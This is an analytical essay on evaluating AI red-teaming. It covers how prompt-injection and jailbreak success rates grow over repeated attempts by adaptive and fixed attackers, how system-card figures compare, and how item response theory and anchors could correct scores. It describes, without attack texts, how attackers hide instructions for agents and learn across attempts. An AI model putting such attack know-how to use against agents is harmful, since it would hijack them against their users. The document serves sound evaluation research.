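Run length matters differently when the attacker needs only one success. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) sets AI attackers against AI assistants in 21 scenarios, such as getting an assistant to leak a password or accept a rejected paper. The attacker has up to 15 rounds per battle and remembers the earlier ones, while the assistant starts each round with no memory of them. The attacker's memory doesn't carry over to the next battle, so this is a reset run.

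Three models played both roles across 945 battles. The table gives the share of battles in which the attacker had succeeded by a given round.

| Rounds counted | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

A test that counted only the first round would have found almost nothing. The totals were still rising at round 15, where Jain and colleagues stopped to limit costs. They calculated the earlier rows from the same battles, so an attacker that knew it had only three rounds might have done better or worse than the second row suggests.

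Repetition alone doesn't explain the rise. On three of the scenarios, Jain and colleagues also ran attackers that couldn't see their earlier attempts or the target's replies. These attackers won none of 36 battles with 15 attempts each, while attackers with access to that history won 13 of 36.

Each success still depends partly on luck. When Jain and colleagues replayed successful sequences word for word against the same target, the sequences worked only 67% of the time.

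### 400 runs against one target

Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, measured how much results vary across repeated runs under the same conditions. Four older models, given the same instructions each time, each attacked the same deliberately insecure server 100 times. The server ran three vulnerable services.

| Services broken | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B |
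|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 runs | 31 runs | 0 runs | 21 runs |
| One | 0 runs | 6 runs | 6 runs | 18 runs |
| Two | 7 runs | 2 runs | 38 runs | 36 runs |
| All three | 85 runs | 61 runs | 56 runs | 25 runs |

A handful of runs could easily miss this variation. GPT-4o-mini broke all three services in 56% of runs, so a set of three runs would all succeed or all fail about a quarter of the time. Erdem recommends at least 30 runs for each pairing of model and target. Each of these runs is closer to a single ANGLER rollout than to a complete evaluation, so the wide spread doesn't contradict the 1.8 points that Huang and colleagues found for an average over 900 rollouts.

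The average can also stay steady while results on individual items change between runs. In *Patch-to-PoC* (2026), an AI system tried to reproduce 100 known flaws in Linux, and succeeded on 56 in one run and 52 in another. It reproduced 11 flaws only in the first run and seven only in the second.

Some of the variation in Erdem's results came from an outage at Claude's provider, not from the attacker or the target. The outage cut short 39 of Claude's 100 runs, and the other 61 all broke all three services. Because the outage got worse over time, Claude's success rate on one service fell from 84% in the first 50 runs to 54% in the last 50. Plotted against run number, this drop would look like a target getting harder to attack. Erdem at first mistook the failed calls for refusals by the model, but corrected this after checking the logs.

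The runs weren't perfectly separate either. One attack tool kept its results between runs, so 398 of the 400 runs started with some information from earlier ones. Erdem estimates that this saved at most 30 seconds per run and didn't change the number of steps. Saved results from another tool could matter more, so a true reset run has to clear them as well as the attacker's notes.

### Running out of ideas

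An attacker may stop finding new successes because the target has no more weaknesses that the attacker can reach, or because the attacker keeps trying variations of the same idea. Jain and colleagues' data include a clear case of an attacker's limits. In the rejected-paper scenario, GPT-5.4 won none of 20 battles against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its success rate stayed at zero through all 15 rounds. Gemini won 15 of 20 when it attacked a copy of itself.

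Learning can narrow the range of attacks an attacker uses. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker by rewarding its successes and found that it came to rely on a few kinds of attack. They tried two fixes meant to keep its wording varied, but neither restored the variety of its strategies.

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, followed this loss of variety through three training runs. The memory here is the attacker's own weights, which changed in 24 updates. After each update, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 goals. Software converted every attack into a list of numbers that represents its content, and Tava measured the average distance d between attacks on the same goal. The share of variety left after u updates is

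variety retained = Σ d(goal, u) / Σ d(goal, 0), summed over goals

A value of 1 means the attacks are as varied as they were before training. The table gives this value, followed by the share of goals achieved on the first attempt against the original, untrained target.

| Updates | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.08, 42% | 0.84, 4% | 0.79, 35% |
| 16 | 0.67, 92% | 0.77, 38% | 0.79, 58% |
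| 24 | 0.63, 85% | 0.61, 58% | 0.63, 77% |

The attacker lost almost 40% of its variety while becoming far more successful. Part of the loss comes from the measure, because attacks grew longer during training and longer attacks tend to look more alike. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the loss was about 30%. Tava also decided to end training after seeing variety fall below the chosen threshold in all three runs, which makes the result look somewhat more certain than it is.

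The study shows that ASR can rise while the range of attacks narrows. ANGLER's ASR could hide the same narrowing, because it counts every successful rollout, even if the attacker keeps reusing one trick. The study doesn't show a curve that flattened because the attacker ran out of ideas, since success was generally still rising.

A target that has learned to resist a narrow attacker may also look safer than it is. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a target alongside their attacker, and the attack success rate fell from 18.8% to 4.7% on one standard set of harmful requests, but only from 39.3% to 24.0% on an outside collection of jailbreaks. They suggest that the attacker's lack of variety may explain the smaller drop.

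Tava's three runs also show that a single endpoint can be misleading when the attacker learns. The runs ended with nearly the same variety score, but one family of strategies produced 79% of the successes in the last round of training in run 1 and 32% in run 3. After 16 updates, the success rates were 92%, 38% and 58%, a far wider spread than in ANGLER's three runs. With 26 goals, chance in the sampling of attacks can't explain a gap of 54 points, so the attackers had learned at very different speeds.

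### What the final rate leaves out

A learning curve shows how much time a defender has. In Jain and colleagues' battles, about a third of the successes came by round 3. Blocking an attacker after three failures would therefore have prevented the other two thirds, as long as the attacker couldn't return under another name.

The curve also shows whether further attempts are worthwhile. In *Patch-to-PoC*, two runs together reproduced 63 of the 100 flaws. A third attempt at the remaining 37 reproduced one more, and further attempts added none. The final rate of 64% alone doesn't show that successes had levelled off. If they had still been rising, 64% would be a much worse guide to what a patient attacker could do.

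Late discoveries can change which target looks safer. After ten rounds in Jain and colleagues' test, attackers had won 23 battles against Claude Opus 4.6 and 21 against GPT-5.4. In the last five rounds, they won two more against Opus and nine more against GPT-5.4. The final difference, 25 wins to 30, could be due to chance, but the attackers' total had nearly levelled off against Opus while it was still rising against GPT-5.4.

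## Repeated attempts in system cards and human red-teaming contests

When an AI company releases a model, it usually publishes a *system card*, a document describing the tests it ran. Anthropic's cards include success rates for *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file that an AI agent will read. Many of these rates are given for a set number of attempts, such as 1, 10 or 100. The attempts come from two different kinds of test, which press reports have confused.

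### Fixed attacks and an adaptive attacker

The first kind of test uses attacks that people wrote beforehand. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) uses the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark from Gray Swan, a security company. Thousands of red-teamers refined attacks against leading models in Gray Swan's online arena, and the company selected the attacks that worked on several models. The card shows the results only in charts, one for hidden instructions alone and one that adds direct attacks by the user. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the widely quoted attack success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred.

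The second kind uses Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which combines search, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and ideas from human testers. Its rates for the same model differ greatly from those on the ART curve.

| Shade against Opus 4.5, no extra safeguards | 1 attempt | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, extended thinking | 0.3% | 10.0% |
| Coding, standard thinking | 0.7% | 17.5% |
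| Computer use, extended thinking | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Computer use, standard thinking | 0.71% | 28.6% |

A VentureBeat article comparing Anthropic's and OpenAI's red teaming wrongly gave the rise from 4.7% to 63% as Shade's result in coding environments. The system card reports at most 17.5% for Shade in those environments, with twice as many attempts. The two tests also use different scenarios, so these figures don't show that Shade is the weaker attacker.

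The "1 attempt" rate for coding must be an average over many attempts at each scenario. The 200-attempt rates match whole numbers out of 40, the number of coding scenarios in Anthropic's later cards, but the one-attempt rate of 0.3% is much less than one scenario out of 40. The later cards define the one-attempt rate as the share of all attempts that succeeded. If Shade improves during its 200 attempts, this average is higher than the success rate of its first attempt.

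### What a hundred attempts should give

If every ART attempt succeeded independently with probability 4.7%, the chance of at least one success would be 38% in ten attempts and 99% in a hundred. The reported rates are lower, at 33.6% and 63%, so the attempts can't all be independent and equally likely to succeed. Some goals must be harder than others, or some attacks weaker. Differences between attacks could explain the gap only if the attacker keeps retrying the same one, since drawing a new attack at random each time would average them out.

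A simple model fits the data if each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success on 63% of goals and no chance on the other 37%. The predicted success rates are 4.7% for one attempt, 34% for ten and 63% for a hundred, almost exactly as reported.

But an attacker that learns can produce the same curve. Suppose that for 40% of goals, 10% of attempts succeed throughout. For another 23%, 3% of attempts succeed at first, rising to 5% after five tries because the attacker has learned. For the remaining 37%, no attempt ever succeeds.

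| Attempts | Reported | All goals alike, independent | Goals differ, no learning | Goals differ, attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 34.1% | 33.8% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% | 63.0% | 62.8% |

A third explanation is that all goals are equally hard but the attacker runs out of ideas. The attacker's chance of success would have to average about 4% per attempt over the first ten attempts and 0.65% over the next ninety. We can rule out learning during the test for ART because its attacks are fixed. The curve alone couldn't rule it out, and readers often have only the curve for an adaptive attacker such as Shade.

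Success rates also flatten over repeated attempts in computer-use tests, in which an agent operates a screen. For Claude Opus 4.6 without safeguards, VentureBeat reported in a later article a success rate of 17.8% for a single attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. If each attempt independently had a 17.8% chance of success, the rate would pass 98% after 20 attempts. Anthropic's later computer-use tests had 14 scenarios, and 78.6% matches 11 of 14, so three scenarios probably withstood all 200 attempts.

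More detailed counts help only a little. In Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), Shade made 2,800 attempts across 14 computer-use scenarios, and 0.54% of them (about 15) succeeded, all in one scenario. That scenario may be much easier to attack than the others, or Shade may have found one attack that worked there and reused it. To separate these explanations, an outsider would need the results in the order they happened, and preferably a second run in which Shade's memory was cleared after each attempt.

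### One model in two cards

By July, Anthropic had retired ART because its models were scoring at or near the maximum. It replaced ART with the Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark, which has 1,130 fixed attacks in 28 scenarios. An attacker had a 2.0% chance of succeeding within 15 attempts against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against its predecessor, Opus 4.8.

Two months later, in the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026), Anthropic reported a rate of 4.8% for Opus 5 with the same number of attempts. The model hadn't changed, but the benchmark had grown to 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios, and the tests now ran with classifiers that pass certain risky requests to an older model, usually Opus 4.8. The card doesn't separate the effects of these two changes.

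The newer Fable 5.1 scored 1.0%, about a fifth of the September figure for Opus 5, which comes from the same test. Comparing it with the July figure instead would make the risk look like half that of Opus 5.

Opus 5's results against Shade changed far more. Each row below covers the same 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts per scenario and the model's thinking switched on.

| Test of Opus 5 | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken |
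|---|---|---|
| July card, Shade | 0.56% | 13 of 40 |
| September card, Shade | 2.68% | 27 of 40 |
| September card, stronger Shade | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |

The increase from 0.56% to 2.68% may be due entirely to a substitution in the model being tested. In the September test, Opus 4.8 supplied 57% of the valid responses attributed to Opus 5. Shade had succeeded in 7.03% of attempts against Opus 4.8 in July, so a mixture of the two models in those proportions would be expected to score about 4.2%, which is higher than the 2.68% observed.

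Sonnet 5 could have shown whether the attacker changed between the two cards, because the classifiers never replaced it in this test. With thinking, it scored 0.31% in July and 0.3% in September, with seven scenarios broken both times. Its results with added safeguards also matched. This would be good evidence that the attacker stayed the same if Gray Swan had tested Sonnet 5 again, but the match is so exact that Anthropic may have reprinted the earlier results.

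The increase to 90.93% comes from a stronger attacker. Gray Swan trained the new version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks, and using it also changed which models look safest.

| Target, with thinking | Earlier Shade | Stronger Shade |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% |

Opus 5 went from second best to worst. So comparing models within one card, against one attacker, is safer than comparing percentages between cards, but a better attacker may change even the ranking. The same caution applies to the summary in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which rates that model as similar to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test.

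Fable 5.1's 56.87% is also hard to interpret because it depends heavily on how often the classifiers hand requests over to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. Every successful attack came through Opus 4.8, which answered about 64% of requests, so the attacker must have succeeded in nearly 90% of the cases that model handled. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a success. This is encouraging, but the classifiers determined which requests Fable 5.1 answered, and those may have been the less dangerous ones.

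### What the cards disclose about Shade

Anthropic's Opus 4.5 card describes Shade as continually improving, but does not state its version or which models it practised on. The July card adds that Gray Swan optimised the attacker on the test scenarios against "a previous set of models" and then transferred it to the new ones. The September card says that the earlier models were Claude models and that the attacker then ran "unchanged".

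Shade therefore practises on the goals it will later be given, as AutoDAN-Turbo did, although on different targets. Anthropic calls this a deliberately permissive threat model, since a real attacker would rarely know the exact deployment or get so many tries. This setup is a reasonable stress test, but it doesn't measure how well Shade attacks unfamiliar tasks.

The word "unchanged" suggests something close to a frozen run. But Anthropic says the same tests measure attackers who refine their attacks as they interact with the model, so Shade presumably still adapts within a scenario. None of the three cards states whether Shade carries notes or examples from one scenario to the next. If it does, the order of the 40 scenarios could affect the score, and the cards don't give that order.

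Anthropic does warn about some comparisons. In July it said Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was not directly comparable on the IPI benchmark, because that model had been a target in the contest that supplied the attacks. In September it disclosed that earlier runs of Claude 5 models labelled "without thinking" had used thinking. It also noted that older models' scores on its election tests differ from those in earlier cards because the evaluation had changed. It gives no such general warning for the prompt-injection results, though they need one at least as much.

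The browser tests changed in several ways at once, so a trend in their results would mostly reflect those changes. For Opus 4.5, an adaptive attacker had 100 attempts per environment, a language model graded the results, and the success rate counted only attacks that the agent actually encountered. By September 2026, the test used ten attempts in each of 110 environments, a program graded the results, and the attacks had first been developed against Opus 4.7.

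### Twelve defences and five hundred people

All three cards cite *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) as a reason not to rely on fixed attacks. The paper tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. The defences included special instructions to the model, extra training, text filters, and hidden checks for whether the model had been hijacked.

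"The Attacker Moves Second" compared static attacks with adaptive ones, which try an attack, score the result and use the score to choose the next attempt. Depending on the defence, the automated attackers used gradients (calculations of which changes to the text would help most), reinforcement learning or search. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences. In a separate contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, people collectively defeated every defence they faced.

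These results are strong evidence that a low score on static attacks doesn't mean a defence is secure. They are weaker evidence about how much learning contributes, because the adaptive attackers had feedback, larger budgets and methods tuned to each defence, and the study wasn't designed to measure the effect of memory separately.

The contest result isn't directly comparable with the automated one either, because a defence counted as beaten if any participant beat it. If each of 500 people independently had a 1% chance, at least one would succeed 99.3% of the time. The 100% success rate is therefore for the participants as a group, and a typical participant could be much less successful. For a developer whose product has millions of users, though, the group's success rate may be the more relevant one.

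### How a contest becomes a benchmark

The contest behind the IPI benchmark drew a similar number of people. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe 464 participants who made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios covering tool use, coding and computer use. An attack succeeded only if it made the agent take a harmful action without revealing this to the user in its reply. Overall, 8,648 attempts (3.2%) succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

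Participants made nearly 600 attempts each on average, which gave them many chances to learn. Some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios, so one discovery could produce many successes. The success rate per attempt therefore depends on the participant's experience. Suppose a participant needs 50 attempts to find an attack on one model, and the attack then works on the first try in nine more scenarios. The success rate is ten in 59, or 17%. If the first success on a second model takes 500 attempts, the rate is 2%, even though the participant breaks the same ten scenarios. A participant who started with a working attack for each model would score 100% on both.

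Contestants also choose which models to attack and in what order, so the resulting rates don't show how each model would fare against equally experienced people. The same problem arises with an automated attacker that keeps its memory between models.

Gray Swan turns contest attacks into fixed benchmarks, which reflect only what the contestants learned during the contest. Anthropic points out that models targeted in a contest usually do worse on the resulting benchmark, because people tailored many of the attacks to them. In September it stopped reporting scores for those models. This removes one unfair comparison, but contestants still never had the chance to look for weaknesses peculiar to the remaining models. Dziemian and colleagues' contest suggests that some people would have found them.

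### Counting expert hours

Another way to measure a model's resistance is to time how long skilled people take to break it. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the UK AI Security Institute describes its experts' search for *universal jailbreaks* for biological misuse, which are single methods that work across a range of harmful requests. The experts took about ten minutes to find one for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later, roughly a fortyfold increase. The institute still found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

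The time to a first success is easier to understand than a success rate, and it stays informative even when every model eventually breaks. But it varies a great deal from one search to the next. If each of the two times came from a single search with a constant chance of success per minute, two equally resistant models would produce a gap this large in this direction about once in 43 comparisons. The improvement is probably real, but under the same assumptions the true ratio of the models' average times could be anywhere from just over 1 to more than 1,600.

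The experts also had six more months of practice when they reached the second model. If they had become three times faster in that period, they would have needed 21 hours instead of seven at their earlier skill level. The safeguards would then have improved about 126-fold, which is more than the reported figure.

Experience can also slow testers down. They may start with methods that worked on the last model, which its developer is most likely to have blocked. An expert in one company's safeguards may be almost a beginner with another's, so a comparison between companies could partly reflect which company's models the team has tested more often.

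Asking the same people to attack the old model again would not give a fair comparison, because they remember how they broke it. New testers with similar training would avoid that problem, though they would have read about many of the same methods. A report of how long experts spent attacking a model is more useful if it includes the number of testers, their earlier exposure to the developer's models, and the results of failed searches. Leaving out failures would make resistant models look weaker than they are, since only the quicker searches would count.

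### Graders who change their standards

People who judge the results learn as well. Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine practitioners grade the output of language models and set rules for automatic grading. The participants needed criteria to grade, but grading also changed those criteria. They added rules when they saw a new kind of mistake, and reinterpreted old rules when they saw what the model usually produced. Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift*. The study is small and covers ordinary product tasks, so it doesn't show how often drift would change a safety score.

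An older experiment suggests that as models become safer, evaluators' standards might drift toward counting milder outputs as harmful. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment* (2018), Levari and colleagues showed people a long series of dots ranging from purple to blue and asked them to identify the blue ones. When blue dots became rare, participants began to call some purple dots blue, even when the researchers warned them about the effect or paid them to be consistent. Participants who reviewed research proposals rejected more of the innocuous ones when clearly unethical proposals became rare.

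If red-team graders react the same way, they will count milder responses as successful attacks when clear successes become scarce. Suppose the true success rate falls from 10% on an old model to 2% on a new one, and graders who made no mistakes on the old model now count 3% of failed attacks as successes. They will report a drop from 10% to 4.9%, missing more than a third of the improvement. Mixing responses from both models, without telling graders which model produced each one, would at least apply the same shifting standard to both.

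Automatic grading doesn't depend on a human reader who may tire or become inconsistent, but people still revise its rules. According to *Gray Swan*, a reference page on the company, Gray Swan and Anthropic found and corrected grading problems in ART while testing Claude Mythos Preview. Opus 4.5's ART scores of 4.7%, 33.6% and 63% predate that correction, so they aren't directly comparable with the scores Anthropic published afterwards.

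## Computerized adaptive tests: how a changing test keeps scores comparable

Exam boards have long used *computerized adaptive tests*, which choose each question based on the person's answers so far. Two people who sit the same exam may therefore have few questions in common, but the board still reports their scores on one scale. The NCLEX, a licensing exam for nurses, works this way, as does MAP Growth, which schools use to track students' progress in subjects such as mathematics and reading. The method depends on knowing how hard each question is.

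### Half right, two logits apart

*Item response theory*, the statistics behind these exams, puts a person's ability and a question's difficulty on the same scale. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, the chance of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

where θ is the person's ability and b is the question's difficulty. If the two are equal, the chance is 50%. If ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73%, and two units make it 88%. The same formula can be turned round:

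ln(P / (1 − P)) = θ − b

The left side is the log-odds, or *logit*, of a correct answer, and the units of the scale are also logits.

Suppose Ana and Ben each answer half their questions correctly, but Ana's questions all have difficulty +1 and Ben's all have difficulty −1. A success rate of 50% means that θ − b = 0, so the best estimate of Ana's ability is +1 and the best estimate of Ben's is −1. Despite their equal raw scores, the model predicts that Ana would get 88% of Ben's questions right and Ben only 12% of Ana's.

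*The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) shows the same problem in a simulated security test. A weak system faces only the three easiest of six types of attack, while a more secure one faces the four hardest. Averaging the scores without accounting for difficulty can then make the weak system look more secure.

### Choosing the next question

The board first *calibrates* a bank of questions by giving them to many people and estimating each question's difficulty from the answers. During the exam, the computer estimates the candidate's ability, picks the unused question that will give the most information about that ability, updates the estimate based on the candidate's answer, and repeats.

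In the Rasch model, a question provides P(1 − P) of information, where P is the candidate's chance of answering correctly. Information peaks at 0.25 when that chance is 50%, because a predictable answer adds little. The NCSBN, which runs nursing exams, therefore programs its computer to pick questions that the candidate has a 50% chance of answering correctly (NCSBN, 2021). The standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one over the square root of the total information. Twenty questions at 50% give a standard error of 0.45 logits. If the candidate had an 88% chance on every question, the same precision would take 48 questions.

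Suppose abilities in the population follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If a candidate correctly answers a first question of difficulty 0, their most probable ability is 0.40. The next question should have a difficulty near 0.40. A correct answer raises the estimate to 0.74, and a wrong one lowers it to 0.07.

According to NCLEX's *Computerized Adaptive Testing (CAT)*, the exam usually stops when there is 95% certainty that the candidate's ability is above or below the passing standard. Ignoring any minimum length, reaching that certainty takes about 16 well-matched questions for someone whose estimate is one logit above the standard, and about 62 for someone half a logit above. If the exam reaches its maximum length without that certainty, the result is based on the final ability estimate.

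### Why the selection rule drops out

It may seem that choosing questions on the basis of past answers must bias the result. The reason it need not is visible in the probability of a candidate's whole record, which is a product over all the questions:

Pr(record) = Π Pr(question k | earlier answers) × Pr(answer k | θ, question k)

The first factor describes the computer's selection rule. The rule uses only the answers already in the record, not θ, so this factor has the same value whatever ability we try in the formula and doesn't affect which ability makes the record most likely. The rest of the formula is the same as for a fixed test with the same questions.

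Mislevy and Wu (1996), in *Missing Responses and IRT Ability Estimation*, treated the unasked questions as missing data. They showed that the data are "missing at random", since the recorded answers explain which questions are missing, but not "missing completely at random". Mislevy and Chang (1998), in *Does Adaptive Testing Violate Local Independence?*, resolved the apparent conflict between adaptive testing and the usual theory by including the selection of questions in the model.

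The argument covers estimates that use the full probability model, but not every statistic computed from the answers. Simple averages of adaptively collected data, for example, can be biased. *Adjusted Residuals for Evaluating Conditional Independence in IRT Models* (van Rijn, Ali and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example of another problem. Everyone starts with question A, then those who get it wrong receive an easier question B, and those who get it right receive a harder question C. Everyone who sees C has therefore got A right, whatever their ability, so a standard check for links between questions can go wrong.

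Comparable scores also require a correct model. The question difficulties must be accurate and stay constant during the exam. Answers must be independent given ability (θ), meaning that once we know θ, one answer gives no further information about another. If question 7 reveals the answer to question 8, the scoring counts the same knowledge twice and underestimates the error. If candidates learn from the early questions, no single θ describes their ability throughout the exam.

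### Leaked questions and drifting difficulty

A computer that always picks the most informative question will use its best questions over and over, so early candidates can pass them on to later ones. *Compromised Item Detection for Computerized Adaptive Testing* describes one common remedy, which is to cap the share of candidates who may see any question, for example at 20%. An adaptive design for PISA, the international school survey, instead adds randomness to the selection. As *Methodological aspects of the highly adaptive testing design for PISA* explains, the random part is largest at the start, when the ability estimate is rough, and shrinks as the test goes on. Both remedies give up some precision for security because they sometimes skip the most informative question.

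Difficulties can also drift because teaching changes or the original calibration was poor. Suppose one question in five has become a logit easier than its recorded difficulty, and a candidate of ability 0 gets questions with a recorded difficulty of 0. The candidate will answer about 55% correctly and receive an ability estimate of 0.19. Sahin Kursad, Cokluk Bokeoglu and Cikrikci (2022) simulated such drift in *The study of the effect of item parameter drift on ability estimation*, making 5% to 20% of questions 0.5 to 1 logit easier. Precision fell as the exam kept reusing the affected bank.

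Earlier studies disagreed about how much drift matters, and results from real exams differ too. *MAP Growth Item Parameter Drift Study* (Wei He, 2022) re-estimated the difficulty of thousands of questions from answers collected at least four years after their first calibration. The average change was at most 0.06 logits in any subject, and rescoring old tests with the new difficulties moved the average score by no more than 0.03. Some individual scores moved much further, including one mathematics score that fell by half a logit. By contrast, *Item parameter drift in computerized adaptive testing* compared two calibrations of an English test for Spanish speakers and concluded that the test's question bank needed updating.

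The MAP Growth study flagged between 4.2% and 6.9% of questions as unstable, close to the 5% that its statistical screen would flag by chance. That screen compares each question's change with the median change, so if every question had become half a logit easier, none would have stood out. This problem is general because the Rasch formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, θ − b. If every candidate's ability and every question's difficulty rose by half a logit, every probability of a correct answer would stay the same. To tell whether candidates have improved or questions have become easier, the board needs an *anchor*, something it has good reason to believe has not changed.

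Anchors also let a board update its question bank while the exam is in use. The board mixes new questions with calibrated ones and uses the calibrated ones to measure the candidates' abilities. If candidates with an ability of 0.5 get a new question right 73% of the time, its difficulty must be about −0.5. *Overview and current management of computerized adaptive testing in licensing/certification examinations* describes a routine for old questions. If a question's difficulty moves moderately in the same direction in two successive question pools, the board adopts the average of the two estimates. If it moves a lot, the board withdraws the question.

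### Language models as candidates

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, applied these methods to six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, which they calibrated on results from 102 language models. They gave each question a second property, its discrimination a:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

A question with high discrimination, a, sharply separates models whose ability is just below its difficulty from those just above it. The information becomes a²P(1 − P), so the computer tends to choose such questions. It therefore also tends to avoid mislabelled questions, which usually discriminate poorly. On the MMLU benchmark, a random set of 100 questions contained 0.75 mislabelled ones on average, and an adaptive set contained 0.01.

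Hofmann and colleagues tested six models at many points during training. The table gives the average error in predicting a model's rank on one benchmark from its result on another that tests the same skill.

| Questions | Random, plain accuracy | Random, ability estimate | Adaptive, ability estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| 50 | 15.2 | 11.1 | 8.8 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
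| 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |

With ten questions, the adaptive test halved the error, and more than half of that gain came from scoring by ability instead of accuracy. With 500 questions, it improved rank predictions little, but its scores still jumped only about half as much between successive points in training. Questions that no calibration model could answer all receive the same maximum difficulty. A much stronger model soon reaches these questions, and the test can't measure how much stronger it is. Hofmann and colleagues therefore recommend updating the calibration regularly.

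In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) extended the method to six safety benchmarks. Here θ is a model's safety, and a difficult item is one that draws unsafe responses even from fairly safe models. On AIR-Bench 2024, ranking ten held-out models with six adaptively chosen items out of 5,694 gave an average correlation of 0.91 with the full benchmark's ranking, compared with 0.73 for six random items.

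A correlation of 0.91 can still leave many models out of order. Swapping the first model with the second, the third with the fourth and so on down the list of ten would still give a correlation of 0.94. Six items can therefore sort safe models from unsafe ones, but can't reliably rank models that are similarly safe. The advantage over random choice also almost disappears with 38 items, when adaptive selection gave 0.94 and random selection gave 0.93. On HarmBench, the benchmark behind AutoDAN-Turbo's scores, 17 adaptive items gave 0.90 and 17 random ones gave 0.92.

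Calibration is weaker for models than for people. The MAP Growth study had over 200,000 test sittings per question on average, while the AIR-Bench difficulties came from 72 models. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that calibration has to be checked when there are few models and many questions. Spagliardi and colleagues warn that their difficulty estimates depend on which models they tested. They add that safety may not be a single trait, since a model can resist direct requests and still follow hidden instructions.

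### When the questions grow stronger

All of these tests adapt by choosing among fixed questions, each meant to be as hard at the end of the exam as at the beginning. A test with an attacker that learns is more like an exam whose questions get harder each time the candidate answers one.

In logits, a simple model of such an attacker is

log-odds of success = s(t) − r − d

where s(t) is the attacker's strength at position t, r is the target's resistance and d is the difficulty of the goal. As in the Rasch model, only differences matter. If the ASR rises along a series of targets, the attacker may have become stronger or the later targets may be weaker, and the results alone fit both explanations.

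The argument about the selection rule also no longer justifies the estimate. In an exam, earlier answers affect only which question comes next, but in a carry-over run, earlier outcomes also change the chance of success on later attempts. An analyst who applies the ordinary exam model to such a run will mistake the attacker's progress for weakness in the target.

### Correcting a score with an anchor

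Exam boards' use of anchors can be borrowed. The experimenter picks a fixed target and a fixed set of goals, and measures the attacker against them at the start of the run and again at the end. Suppose the attacker's ASR on this anchor rises from 40% to 55%. The anchor hasn't changed, so the rise measures the attacker's improvement:

ln(0.55 / 0.45) − ln(0.40 / 0.60) = 0.20 − (−0.41) = 0.61

That is twice the 0.3 logits at which, according to Wei He, exam programmes commonly flag a question as potentially unstable.

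Suppose the attacker faces a new target at the end of the run and scores 60%, which is 0.41 logits. If its learning helped equally against both targets, it would have scored 0.41 − 0.61 = −0.20 logits, or about 45%, against the new target at the start of the run.

Subtracting the anchor's 15 points from 60% happens to give the same answer, but for a new target scored at 10%, subtraction gives an impossible −5%, while the logit calculation gives 5.7%.

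The correction adds uncertainty. With 100 independent trials for each of the three rates, the shift of 0.61 has a 95% interval from about 0.04 to 1.17. The corrected 45% has an interval from 29% to 62%, compared with 50% to 69% for the uncorrected 60%. A small anchor test can therefore replace bias with considerable noise. Even with 1,000 anchor trials at each end, the corrected rate's interval is 35% to 56%, because the new target still has only 100 trials.

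If the experimenter has saved the attacker's starting memory, running that frozen copy against the new target is better because it measures the 45% directly. The anchor is most useful when nobody can restore the starting state, as with human experts or an automated attacker that its owner keeps upgrading.

### When the shift is unequal

Some evidence supports working in logits. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) fits a straight line to the log-odds of attack success against the capability gap between attacker and target. On such a line, a given gain in the attacker's capability raises the log-odds of success by the same amount against every target, apart from scatter. But a notebook of tricks, unlike general capability, may work on one target and be useless on another.

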